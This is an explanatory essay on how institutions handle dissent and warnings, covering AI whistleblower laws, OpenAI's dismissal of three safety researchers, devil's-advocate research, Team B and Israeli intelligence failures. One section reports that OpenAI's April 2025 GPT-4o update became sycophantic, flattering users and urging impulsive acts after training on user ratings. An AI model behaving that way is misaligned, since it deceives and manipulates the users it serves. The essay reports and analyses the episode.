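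The American bill would directly protect people who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Neither version had become law by 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues argued for strengthening them. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

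The bill would protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. This is the right test for a warning, because employees can judge only the evidence they have at the time. If the law protected only people who were right, someone who thought there was a 20% chance of disaster would take a large personal risk by reporting it, even though a regulator could easily investigate it.

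### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute that has drawn the most attention to these laws began on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the Journal's report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

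OpenAI first said that the three employees it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later described a pattern of misconduct, telling NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In a memo to staff, one of its research leaders wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

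Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in. He said the company told him, only orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while the investigation was under way, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

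Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models *monitorable*, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice when it is planning something harmful. He said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In the letter, he and his colleagues wrote that he had kept his managers informed, worked with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

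OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to The Information, a news site that had reported on security worries about OpenAI's Astra model.

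Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three employees did or which rules they broke. The three employees have given a more detailed account, but they have an obvious interest in it and may not know everything the company's investigation found. Both sides could also be partly right, because managers may let employees break a rule for a long time and start enforcing it only when those employees become inconvenient. An independent reviewer could compare what Korbak sent METR with the written policies and his managers' instructions at the time, without publishing any of it.

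Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not help him, because METR is a private auditor and the law does not list private auditors among the people an employee can report to. Balesni's discussions with executives and board members look closer to what the law covers, but he would have to show that he disclosed a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, and that this contributed to his dismissal.

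Korbak and colleagues also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their evidence is second-hand, because they had already left. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about slowing AI development that summer, so many were willing to disagree in public before the dismissals. Fewer would plausibly do so now. If staff do not know which conduct led to the dismissals, their safest course is to avoid anything resembling what their colleagues did, including permitted conversations with auditors. OpenAI could reduce that fear without changing its decision by telling staff which kinds of conduct it had punished.

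Dismissal can also weaken a warning in a way that reinstatement or back pay doesn't fully repair. Balesni helped found the safety organisation Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI security institute, so neither was obscure. But the next official who hears from them will know that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). If the accusation is fair, it is some reason to check their claims carefully, but if it is unfair, their warnings are discounted because they have lost status they used to have.

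### A lifelong ban on criticism

In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a clause in their contracts that bars them from disparaging the company even after they leave. Two colleagues had resigned the month before over Google's military work, which prompted others to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google said new employees would no longer face restrictions after leaving, but did not change existing contracts.

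The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarises a report by The Washington Post, calls the clause a non-disclosure agreement. A non-disclosure or confidentiality agreement stops people from revealing secret information, whereas a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even using only public information. If a former employee published an article arguing that Google's published safety tests are too weak, the article could comply with a non-disclosure agreement but breach a non-disparagement agreement.

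Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. One employee replied, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may misjudge Google's motives, since companies often leave old terms in standard contracts without much thought. But if Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it from old contracts too.

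Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, such a clause cannot stop British workers from making a *protected disclosure*, which can concern a danger to health or safety as well as a crime. On this point they are better off than most American workers. They qualify for protection more easily when they report to their employer or a suitable regulator than when they go to the press. General criticism of a company's strategy may not qualify. Researchers without legal training will struggle to tell which disclosures are protected, so the clause can deter even people whom a court would protect.

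### Reporting channels inside companies

An employee who trusts the company's own reporting channel may never need these laws. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after setting up its hotline. The policy lets staff report anonymously, bans retaliation, and tells them they can also go to government agencies. In the 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report violations of the policy anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

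SB 53 now makes some of this compulsory. The largest developers must have an anonymous channel for staff who work on serious safety risks, and must give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on what has happened to it. Officers and directors must receive the reports at least every three months. Monthly updates are better than the silence that followed the engineers' requests during *Columbia*'s flight. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires specialists from outside the project to examine claims by the Commission's staff. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a company could send every monthly update without properly testing the evidence.

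The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further into how a company should treat disagreement. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for serious risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The code suggests signs of such a culture. For example, staff can challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys find that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on what they report. Other signs include publishing a whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

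These signs are sensible but hard for a regulator to check. A company can document who is responsible for a risk more easily than it can show that a junior researcher felt free to contradict that person. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on a neighbouring measure, which requires companies to specify who owns, monitors and oversees each risk, because that measure most needs clarifying.

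Staff surveys can also mislead, because people who have formally dissented may be much less positive than their colleagues, as they were at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI company should therefore ask people who have raised a concern what happened next, and someone outside their chain of command should collect the answers. Even five detailed accounts could reveal more than a favourable average from 5,000 people who have never used the channel, though with so few users the company will have to protect their identities.

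### What confidentiality protects

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Safety researchers may know how to bypass a model's safeguards or exploit an unfixed flaw, and publishing those details could help attackers before it helped anyone else. A description of a new training method could help a less careful rival catch up. Staff may also stop writing frank memos if they expect colleagues to pass them on. OpenAI defended the dismissals by saying that its work depended on "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported.

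The dismissed researchers accept part of this argument. They wrote that the leak to The Information had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit the development of models that people cannot monitor. Companies negotiating such limits have to discuss what they are building, and they will say less if they expect it to be leaked to the press.

The case for disclosure is that a company can use the same secrecy to hide its mistakes. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that companies which police themselves will share only what suits them, and that the commitments they signed at the White House in September 2026 do not solve this. They write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. They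 help AI whistleblowers, so they are hardly neutral. Still, delays like these are better evidence for disclosure than the dismissals, whose cause is in dispute.

Secrecy also compounds the effect of fear. Suppose ten people at a company know about a danger, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it to a regulator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 40%. If the company has also restricted the information to two people, it falls to about 10%. These figures are rough because real colleagues influence one another, but a company that tightens access to information for good security reasons should probably also make it safer for the few people who still have it to speak.

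Much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy depends on who receives the information. A confidential report to a regulator with secure systems and technical staff reveals little to rivals or attackers, so a modest suspicion of serious harm is enough to justify one. Publishing the same details can do much more damage and should require stronger grounds, though it may still be right if the danger is close and the authorities have done nothing. Neither trade secrets nor security justifies stopping former staff from criticising a company using public information.

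Independent auditors need detailed information to do their job, but a company has a fair interest in controlling how they share it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could name the people who may speak to an auditor, list the few subjects that need approval first, and give staff a same-day answer when they are unsure. Auditors should also be able to question staff without a manager present, since otherwise the company could use the approval rules to keep bad news from them.

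## Red teams, devil's advocates and real dissenters

People who criticise their own employer take a risk, so some institutions arrange for disagreement instead of waiting for it. A *devil's advocate* is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. A *red team* attacks the institution's plan or conclusion. *Authentic dissent* comes from someone who actually disagrees, so an institution can encourage it but cannot assign it.

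AI companies usually use "red team" in another sense, for people who attack a model to find out how it fails, for example by trying to trick it into giving instructions for building a weapon. A model can withstand all these attacks and still be a mistake to release, so someone also has to challenge the conclusion that it is ready.

The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an extract from a book by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. It abolished the traditional role in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it instead invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that hearing a critic who meant what he said still made the Church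 look harder at the evidence.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups need dissenters partly because groups are bad at combining what their members know. Psychologists study this with a *hidden profile*, a task that members can solve only by pooling what each of them alone knows. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Each student received only some of the facts about the candidates.

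| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| Facts all three students have | 4 strengths | 1 strength, 3 weaknesses |
| Extra facts each student alone has | 2 weaknesses | 2 strengths |
| What each student sees | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| What the group knows in total | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

C is clearly the best candidate but looks the worst to every student. If the students vote without discussion, they will probably choose someone else, even though each has sensibly judged the facts they have. Discussion helps only if they mention facts that the others lack. They often don't, because any of the three can bring up a shared fact, but only one can bring up a private one. People also tend to repeat facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

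### One dissenter in a group of three

Before the discussion, the students wrote down which candidate they preferred. The researchers then formed some groups whose members agreed and some whose members did not, and gave another set of groups all the facts from the start. They analysed 135 groups.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
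| They disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups with a dissenter did better than unanimous groups even when the dissenter was wrong, though a dissenter who was right helped most. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and brought up 71% of the facts instead of 54%. In one unanimous group, the members only told each other whom they preferred and mentioned no facts. Groups in which all three members disagreed did no better than those with a single dissenter.

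The evidence that wrong dissent helps is fairly weak. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance. Garold Stasser and William Titus, whose 1985 experiment introduced the task, found no such benefit. Of their groups with conflicting information, 12% chose correctly, compared with 24% of those without. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that at most 15 of those 57 groups had the mix of opinions the design was meant to produce.

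The 62% figure also needs caution because the researchers could not choose who preferred C. In an earlier test, only about one student in nine preferred C when given partial information, and such people may be better judges or more persuasive than average.

Hidden profiles also make dissent look unusually valuable, because in them a group that agrees at the start is always wrong. In most meetings the majority is probably right. Suppose one decision in ten is a hidden profile. Over 100 decisions, dissent from someone who is also wrong would raise the success rate in those ten from 7% to 26%, preventing about two errors. If it lengthened every meeting by ten minutes for three people, it would take 50 hours in total, or about 26 hours for each error prevented. That assumes dissenters never talk a group out of a correct decision. The extra time is worth spending on a decision about whether to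 launch a space shuttle, but not on the choice of a printer.

### When dissenters keep quiet

The students in these groups had equal rank and little reason to hide their opinions, whereas Rodney Rocha had a boss and a reason to stay silent at the meeting about *Columbia*. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of how such silence affects a group and tested it on teams of AI models.

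In the model, each member has a private belief and sees only what others state publicly. Suppose nearly everyone starts out wrong. In each round, a member who is right but sees a wrong majority goes along with it in public with probability *c*. A member who does so also comes to believe the majority's answer with probability *a*. Members who state their real view can make others reconsider, and *γ* is the net rate at which this moves people towards the right answer.

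The correct minority therefore loses a share *c* × *a* of its members in each round and gains a share (1 − *c*) × *γ*. It grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that

*c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*)

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the limit is 0.6/1.1, or about 55%. The minority shrinks by 39% in a round when dissenters keep quiet 90% of the time, and by 6% when they keep quiet 60% of the time. At 50% it grows by 5%, and the right answer can eventually win. A manager who persuades a few more people to speak up might therefore see no improvement in decisions for a while and wrongly conclude that encouraging dissent is pointless.

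The AI teams mostly behaved as the model predicts. Agents told to answer honestly hid disagreement less, while those told to value cohesion hid it more and gained less from discussion. Forcing every agent to go along with the majority nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forbidding agents to go along with the majority helped only one of four AI models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private. Models that reasoned at length before answering stated their disagreement fairly often but were also quick to adopt the majority's view.

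AI agents have no careers to protect, so these experiments cannot show how often people hide dissent. But the model explains how both silence and stubborn listeners can keep a correct minority from prevailing.

### Why a believer is more persuasive

Nemeth has spent years testing whether a devil's advocate can replace a real dissenter. In a study that she began in 1998 and describes in Spirituality & Health, people sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much money an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum. The computer supplied everyone else's arguments, including those of one "member" who wanted a high sum. This member's arguments were the same for all participants, but some believed they were the member's own opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

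Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a real dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for their original view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that participants suggested more solutions, and more creative ones, after facing someone who dissented unprompted than after facing a devil's advocate, even one they were told believed the assigned view. To test whether the advocate's weakness was seeming insincere, the study told some groups that the advocate held the assigned view, others that the advocate held the opposite view, and others nothing. An accomplice typed the same script in every case, including that of the authentic dissenter, during eight rounds of discussion about a management problem.

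Nemeth's explanation is that people stop arguing seriously with a devil's advocate because they can't persuade someone who is playing a role to change position. The advocate may not try hard either. Business Standard's *Book Extract*, on contrarian teams, points out that devil's advocates gain little by pressing their case and lose nothing if the majority refutes them.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and neither had a correct answer that a group could miss. A third experiment, reported in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), came closer to how institutions handle warnings. Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

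Real and appointed dissent may work well together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) tested whether groups dividing money between two options over several rounds would keep backing a losing one. Groups did this less when their members already disagreed and they also appointed a devil's advocate, perhaps because the role gave a real dissenter permission to keep objecting.

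### The case for assigning someone anyway

Management researchers have judged devil's advocates more favourably. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups of business students working on a company's strategy. Some groups sought consensus, some used a devil's advocate, and some used *dialectical inquiry*, in which one side proposes a plan and the other proposes a rival based on opposite assumptions. Both forms of assigned conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to keep working together.

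*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found a similar pattern among middle managers. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of such experiments also found that devil's advocates improve decisions. A later experiment, Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better ones.

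Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested devil's advocacy on a hidden-profile task. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is better hidden.

The experiments made different comparisons, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between them. Schweiger and his colleagues compared assigned dissent with consensus and judged the quality of a group's final recommendation. Nemeth compared assigned dissent with real dissent and counted the ideas individuals came up with. A devil's advocate can therefore be better than no dissenter but worse than a sincere one. The two literatures still disagree on one point, because Nemeth found no significant benefit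 from devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest the results differ partly because the technique also gives a discussion more structure, which may improve decisions by itself.

An institution that already has a dissenter should listen to that person rather than appoint a devil's advocate. One that has no dissenter will probably gain something by appointing a devil's advocate, particularly if the task takes real work. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that does this after choosing a stock. Someone spends several days writing out why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a routine can get, though nobody has compared the firm's results with and without it.

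### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, held before a project starts, team members imagine that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down reasons why at the same time. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in Harvard Business Review in 2007. It should suit junior staff, who can name a flaw without seeming disloyal because everyone else has to name one too.

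The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its popularity suggests. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study showed that people give more reasons for an outcome when they treat it as certain, but it did not test whether those reasons were correct. Certainty also mattered much more than whether people imagined the event in the past or the future.

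In 2010 Klein and two colleagues tested the premortem on students who were assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. That is useful if they were overconfident, but the experiment could not show whether they were. A premortem is still worth doing before a major decision, because it takes only about an hour and people can check the possible reasons for failure it produces.

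### Software that disagrees

Researchers have recently tried using AI as a devil's advocate, since it can disagree without risking a career. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three strangers choose a job candidate in a text chat. In some groups, an AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate when a consensus formed quickly. Of the groups with the AI, 57% chose correctly, compared with 33% of those without it. The researchers did not test the devil's advocate messages separately, so the summaries or prompts could be responsible for the difference.

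In an earlier, less encouraging experiment, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2025) gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task about which city should host a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more of what they knew, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

The groups' starting opinions may explain part of the difference. In the first experiment, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups had real disagreement for the AI to bring out, whereas in the second, everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong city. This is only a plausible reading, because the AI models and group sizes also differed. But it fits what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found about groups that disagree from the start.

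AI can also pass on a real person's dissent. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups of three "senior" members and one "junior". In one version, the junior could privately send objections to an AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with counterarguments it had generated. Juniors took part more in this version, but they felt less satisfied and, contrary to the researchers' expectations, less safe. They were happier when the AI posted only its own counterarguments. Disguising the source of a serious warning also prevents others from questioning the person who has the evidence.

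### Team B and the Soviet threat

Researchers know the answers to laboratory tasks in advance, but red teams in government have to attack conclusions that may turn out to be right. One of the most famous red teams made its government's estimate worse.

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outsiders, known as Team B, challenge the official estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. They saw the same secret evidence as the government's analysts, who became known as Team A. The most influential panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims. It acknowledged in its report that the organisers had picked members known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official analysts did.

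Pipes's panel made at least one fair criticism, that Team A too readily assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But many of its own claims were badly wrong. It predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it actually had. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that the lack of evidence might mean one had been deployed in secret.

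Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had worked on such estimates, later concluded that almost all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Team B pushed the official analysts further in the wrong direction. A 1989 CIA review found that the analysts' own estimates had for years exaggerated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would improve.

Team B had most of what Nemeth recommends, because its members believed what they wrote and argued it with conviction. Their high status, secret evidence and powerful readers made their false alarm harder to dismiss. The Senate's intelligence committee criticised the exercise in 1978 because the panel represented only one part of expert opinion. Nobody had appointed a second panel of people who thought the CIA was exaggerating the threat. A red team that can find errors in only one direction will move an estimate that way whether or not this makes it more accurate.

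### Israel before 7 October 2023

Israel's military intelligence has a permanent devil's advocate. After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, the Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, blamed intelligence officers for clinging to a theory that Egypt would not go to war. Military intelligence then set up an office to argue against its own assessments. According to a 2007 Brookings Institution paper by Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, the office's staff were experienced officers whom other analysts respected, and their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers.

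This was a much better design than having someone play the dissenter in a meeting, but it did not prevent Israel from being surprised again on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led attackers from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostage. The office's papers are mostly secret, so it is hard to tell whether the office failed to challenge the belief that Hamas did not want a war, or challenged it and failed to persuade others. Better staff might fix the first problem but not the second.

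The evidence about more junior people is clearer. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for an attack like the one on October 7 more than a year before it happened. In July 2023, an experienced analyst in the army's electronic intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but called part of the scenario "totally imaginary".

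Young conscripts who watched the border on screens had also noticed changes. Nearly all were women, and they ranked near the bottom of the army's hierarchy. Several later told the BBC that they had reported Hamas fighters practising raids and hostage-taking. Some told Haaretz that officers would have listened to men in the same job. They were directly alleging a status discount, though there is no way to know how officers would have treated the same warnings from men in the summer of 2023. The colonel's reply to the analyst suggests that the prevailing theory mattered at least as much, because the analyst had both experience and a document as evidence.

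The army's own investigation, published in February 2025, supports that reading. It found that officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza quietly. They had prepared for a ground attack at no more than eight points on the border, but Hamas used about 60 routes. An army investigating itself has reason to blame a shared belief because that spreads the responsibility, but this finding embarrassed its most senior commanders.

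None of the known warnings gave a date, and they probably seemed less pointed at the time than they do in hindsight. They did not justify invading Gaza in July, but they did justify less drastic steps, such as checking what would happen if Hamas carried out the plan and keeping more troops near the fence until someone had explained the exercises. A devil's advocate could have helped in a different way, by collecting reports from the soldiers watching the screens and giving them to people who would otherwise never have read them.

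### A chatbot that felt "slightly off"

OpenAI had authentic dissenters in April 2025, when it was about to update GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new version in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said this one felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI finished launching it on 25 April.

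The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

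The testers worried about the model's tone and style, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, which was the actual problem. Their warning was poor because it gave no mechanism, indicator or estimate of harm. The testers were not low-status. OpenAI discounted their warning because it was subjective and the opposing evidence was quantitative.

Those numbers were less independent than they looked. The update added training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. The company then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating in its trial with users, so a model that had learned to please people would naturally do well. The company also ran no test for sycophancy before launch. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on ratings or on tests that didn't measure sycophancy, so it deserved more weight than a vague complaint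 normally would.

Conventional red-teaming would probably not have helped, because the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and this model was bad for ordinary ones. Someone needed to challenge the conclusion that users' approval meant the model was good. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags" of testers, but it could also have delayed for a few days, asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and written a test based on those. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small chance of a real problem would have justified the delay.

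OpenAI admitted that launching was "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. Most importantly, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good.

OpenAI kept at least its promise to measure sycophancy. In its safety report on GPT-5, published that August, the main version of the model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also reported training GPT-5 specifically to flatter people less. But these scores don't show how OpenAI responds when test results are good and testers are still uneasy, as in April. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how often testers objected to a launch, what it decided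 each time, and how often the testers turned out to be right.

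## Adversarial collaboration and scored forecasts

Before OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, its testers' judgments conflicted with its metrics, and nobody had decided what evidence would settle the disagreement. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree plan a study together and say what each possible result would mean before either side has seen any data.

Few institutions will enter an adversarial collaboration with a stranger, and many warnings leave no time for one. An unknown person can instead earn trust by building a record of accurate forecasts. One method of polling a group can also sometimes find the correct answer when only a minority holds it.

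### How an adversarial collaboration works

Procedures vary, but a full one has five steps.

1. Each side describes the other's view until the other side accepts the description.
2. Together they look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change somebody's view of the main issue.
3. They agree on a test of the crux. Each side writes down what it predicts and what it will conclude if the prediction fails.
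4. A neutral arbiter keeps those records and controls the data.
5. Everyone publishes the results together, including whatever they still disagree about.

The third step, agreeing in advance on what evidence would change each side's position, matters most because people are very good at explaining away results they have already seen. It could have helped Lidia Morawska's group in April 2020. If the WHO had written down which outbreak or measurement would change its position, the petitioners would have known what to look for, and the WHO would have found it harder to ask for something else later.

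Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published an early adversarial collaboration in 2001. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had invented a woman called Linda, who had cared about social justice as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that people stop making this mistake when researchers ask how many women in a group like Linda fit each description. He also thought that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either category. Kahneman expected people to keep making the mistake even when the wording was clearer.

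With Mellers as arbiter, they ran three experiments. People still made the mistake on some versions of the question but made it less often on others. Neither man gave up his general view, but both had to accept the same data. Their paper also proposed rules for later collaborations, including one that lets the arbiter publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

Participants in later collaborations have rarely switched sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that they now knew when each side's theory held. These are self-reports, and people may overstate their open-mindedness, so the true share who changed their minds may be lower.

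### Two theories of consciousness

In April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a much larger test in *Nature*, comparing two leading theories of consciousness. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part.

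Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. These researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture | Largely confirmed |
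| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised while the picture is visible | Not found |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries what the person sees | Confirmed for some features of the pictures but not others |
| Global workspace | Prefrontal activity surges again when the picture disappears | Mostly not found |

Both theories had failed at least one test that their own supporters had accepted, but those supporters argued that the failures did not affect the core of their theory. The fiercest dispute came from outside the collaboration. After the team announced its first results in June 2023, some news reports treated integrated information theory as the winner. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience, and other scientists objected to the label. The dispute was still going on in journals in 2025.

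The open letter attacked the theory's standing more than the consortium's data. Two sides can agree on a fair test and still fail to satisfy people who think neither theory was worth testing. An institution that wants to use the result should therefore ask its decision-makers, before the study begins, whether they accept the test.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried the method on a dispute about the danger from AI. In 2023 it recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were "concerned" specialists, and the rest were "sceptics", including nine *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the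 results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024.

Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

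Argument accounted for little of even this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap, because each side could list the other's best arguments in a final survey. It may matter more elsewhere. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. But only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied,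 and people who find a subject unconvincing may not read about it. The sceptics in the 2023 project had read a great deal about the subject and stayed sceptical.

### What would change their minds

A perfect crux is a question whose answer would bring both sides to the same view, so they disagree only about what the answer will be. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it did not. They differ because the first gives that growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. By 2030 they would know whether it had happened, and they would agree almost completely about the risk.

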